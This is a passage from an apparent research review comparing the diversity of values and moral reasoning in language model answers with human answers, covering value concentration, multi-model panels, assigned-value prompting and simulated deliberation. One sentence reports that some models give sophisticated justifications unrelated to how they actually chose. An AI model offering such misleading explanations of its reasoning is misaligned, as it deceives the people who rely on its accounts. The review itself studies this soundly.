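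The better a model did on a translation test for a language, the more alike its repeated answers in that language were, compared with people's answers. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to expect stronger models to be more varied. The models in Schaeffer's experiment were mostly newer than Jiang's, and they did not repeat themselves less. The average similarity between answers from the same model was still about 0.8.

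### Values in moral explanations

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral reasons that models and people gave for judging the same behaviour. It used 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used, with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. In each judgment, a person said whether the poster's behaviour was acceptable and explained why. Ten models from six families judged each dilemma in the same form, as many times as people had.

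A classifier then extracted the values that each explanation appealed to, and the researchers grouped the 3,783 resulting expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions by models but 35.2% of those by people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of mentions by models and 5.5% by people.

Russo and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the values for each dilemma, on a scale where 1 means that all values are equally common. The average was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. If the scale refers to all 60 values, these averages are equivalent to using about 6.6 and 10.3 values equally often. The gap was widest for dilemmas that divided people, where people appealed to a wider range of values while models still relied on a few.

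The gap between models and people is larger across the whole dataset than within a dilemma. The published shares imply that the effective number of values over all dilemmas is between about 12 and 18 for models and about 39 and 53 for people. People seem to bring up different values in different situations, whereas models appeal to much the same ones each time. The copies in NomicLaw similarly made nearly the same argument in every case.

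The procedure may explain part of the gap between 82% and 35%, though probably not all of it. People had read the full original posts. To stop the models from recognising the posts, Russo and colleagues gave them shorter, more abstract retellings written by GPT-4o-mini, and also told them to be concise. A retelling that omits a child's age or an old family quarrel removes a reason to mention child welfare or loyalty.

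### What a panel of ten models adds

The published value shares appear to pool the explanations of all ten models, which come from six families. Even so, the explanations concentrated on a few values. The paper doesn't report shares for each model, so we can't tell how much narrower a single model's range of values would have been.

Russo and colleagues did test a panel on verdicts. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The average difference was 0.22 for a panel of all ten models, 0.23 for the best single model (OpenAI's o1) and 0.29 for the average single model. Mixing models protects against choosing a bad one, but it does little better than choosing the best one. The models tended to err in the same direction, so their errors did not largely cancel out. On the dilemmas that divided people most,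 the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable", and the panel was off by about 0.3.

Instructions changed the results much more. Russo and colleagues estimated how often people appeal to each value in a given type of dilemma. For each answer, they drew a few values at random according to these frequencies and told the model to judge with those values in mind.

| | People | Models | Models with assigned values |
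|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the models' ten most common values | – | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| Entropy per dilemma | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Difference from human verdicts, all dilemmas | – | 22 points | 8 points |
| Difference from human verdicts, most divided dilemmas | – | 31 points | 5 points |

(The differences for models without assigned values are those of the ten-model panel.)

The instructions told models which values to consider, so the wider range of values was partly guaranteed. The improvement in verdicts is more impressive, because the instructions didn't specify conclusions. But the frequencies came from the same human explanations that the researchers used for the comparison. The method also needs a large collection of human reasons, which someone consulting a panel about a new legal question won't have.

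### Comparisons from 2026

Work from 2026 mostly finds that leading models have similar values, regardless of the country they come from. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten frontier models a standard questionnaire about personal values and asked them to choose between actions in everyday scenarios. American and Chinese models answered almost identically, while the answers of 47 human participants varied widely. However, models and people ranked the values in much the same order, and differed mainly in that models scored all the values higher.

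This complicates a similar finding in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which maps models and people by ten values. The models sit close together at the edge of the region that people occupy. Their position at the edge could partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings, unless the method corrects for it. Large closed models are closest to the more optimistic and open-minded people, and small open models are more scattered. As with the incoherent Basque answers, it isn't clear whether the small models' scatter reflects different values or just less consistent answers.

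Questionnaires record which values a model endorses, but a model can endorse a value without using it in an argument. Machidon and colleagues come closer to comparing arguments, because they asked models and people to choose the reason for each judgment. In cases about duties, such as the toll-booth case, people most often marked the excuse as irrelevant (37.9%), while the strongest models (57.0%) and the open models (55.8%) mostly chose "morally wrong". In other cases, both groups of models rarely cited a broken promise and appealed to harm, respect or justice instead. A panel that combined the strongest models with open ones would have missed the same kinds of reasons as either group alone.

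In one part of that study, models were no narrower than people. For everyday wrongdoing, the most common principle was the prohibition of harm, which made up 41.3% of the principles people named, 34.7% of those the strongest models named, and 37.7% of those the open models named. The annotators and models chose from a fixed list, which may encourage models to name principles they wouldn't bring up on their own. That would fit Russo's much narrower results for free-text explanations.

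Two other studies suggest that models writing freely give a narrower range of reasons than people do. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people and models wrote the moral of the same stories. The models' morals appealed more often than the human ones to the values people mentioned most, such as security and benevolence, and less often to rarer ones, such as power, achievement and pleasure. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted the moral explanations of 13 models by stage of moral reasoning and found that each model, unlike people, stayed at nearly the same stage across dilemmas. Some models also gave sophisticated justifications for choices that fitted a much simpler way of reasoning. Their explanations may therefore be a poor guide to why they chose as they did, although a group that reads them will still respond to them.

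### Can different model families supply different perspectives?

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner argues that mixing model families does not provide the variety of perspectives that human deliberation depends on. When a question has no checkable answer, such as how to reform health care, a good discussion brings together conflicting considerations, so its value depends on who takes part. Citizen assemblies select members at random from different parts of the population for this reason. Nobody can recruit models that way, and the available ones learned from much the same text.

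Flechtner adds that a discussion among such similar agents is easy to mistake for a good one. The agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, and human participants in a European deliberative poll scored 2.98. But when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their meta-consensus rose only about 30% as much as it did in human assemblies (0.029 against 0.099), and it fell on some of the most contested topics.

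Mixing model families raised the starting distance between group members' survey answers from about 6.5 to 9.5. This closed only a quarter of the gap to the human figure of 18.8, less than half the share that mixing closed in Davey's comparison of texts. The two measures are very different, and models may well vary more in how they write than in which considerations they rate highly. Flechtner tested recent models for the time (such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) from five families, but only two groupings that mixed families.

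The starting distances may also understate how much difference mixing models adds. Flechtner ran the models at temperature zero, so the distance of 6.5 between copies probably reflects small irregularities in how providers run the models more than any difference of view. When distances come from independent sources, their squares roughly add. If all of the 6.5 were noise, a real difference of about 6.9 between families would therefore produce the observed 9.5. That is more than the apparent three-point gap between the groups, but still far below the human figure.

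A stronger reply is that the agents had no reason to show the full range of views they can express. Flechtner told them only that they were taking part in a citizens' assembly, and in most runs either added advice on how to deliberate or asked only for a survey. People bring their jobs, families and histories to an assembly without being told to, but a model without instructions gives its most typical answer. Value profiles based on real participants raised the starting distance above the human level, so models can express very different perspectives when told which ones to take. Russo's results with assigned values and Schaeffer's with reworded prompts also support this.

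Flechtner anticipates this reply and answers that the profiles did not make the groups deliberate like people. The groups' meta-consensus fell slightly instead of rising, although with 60 discussions the change could be chance (p = 0.46). This answer is about whether agents combine different perspectives, but someone who wants a panel to list the considerations that bear on a law may need the agents only to raise those perspectives. Even so, the reply supports assigning viewpoints more than mixing model families, since the added variety came from the instructions.

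It is unclear from the transcripts how narrow the agents' arguments were. According to Flechtner, agents rarely defended incompatible positions, and when they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different aspects of a shared position. On a proposal for a new bridge, for example, one agent might discuss safety, another the cost and a third fairness to pedestrians, all in support of the same design. They would disagree about little, but someone counting themes would still find three kinds of argument.
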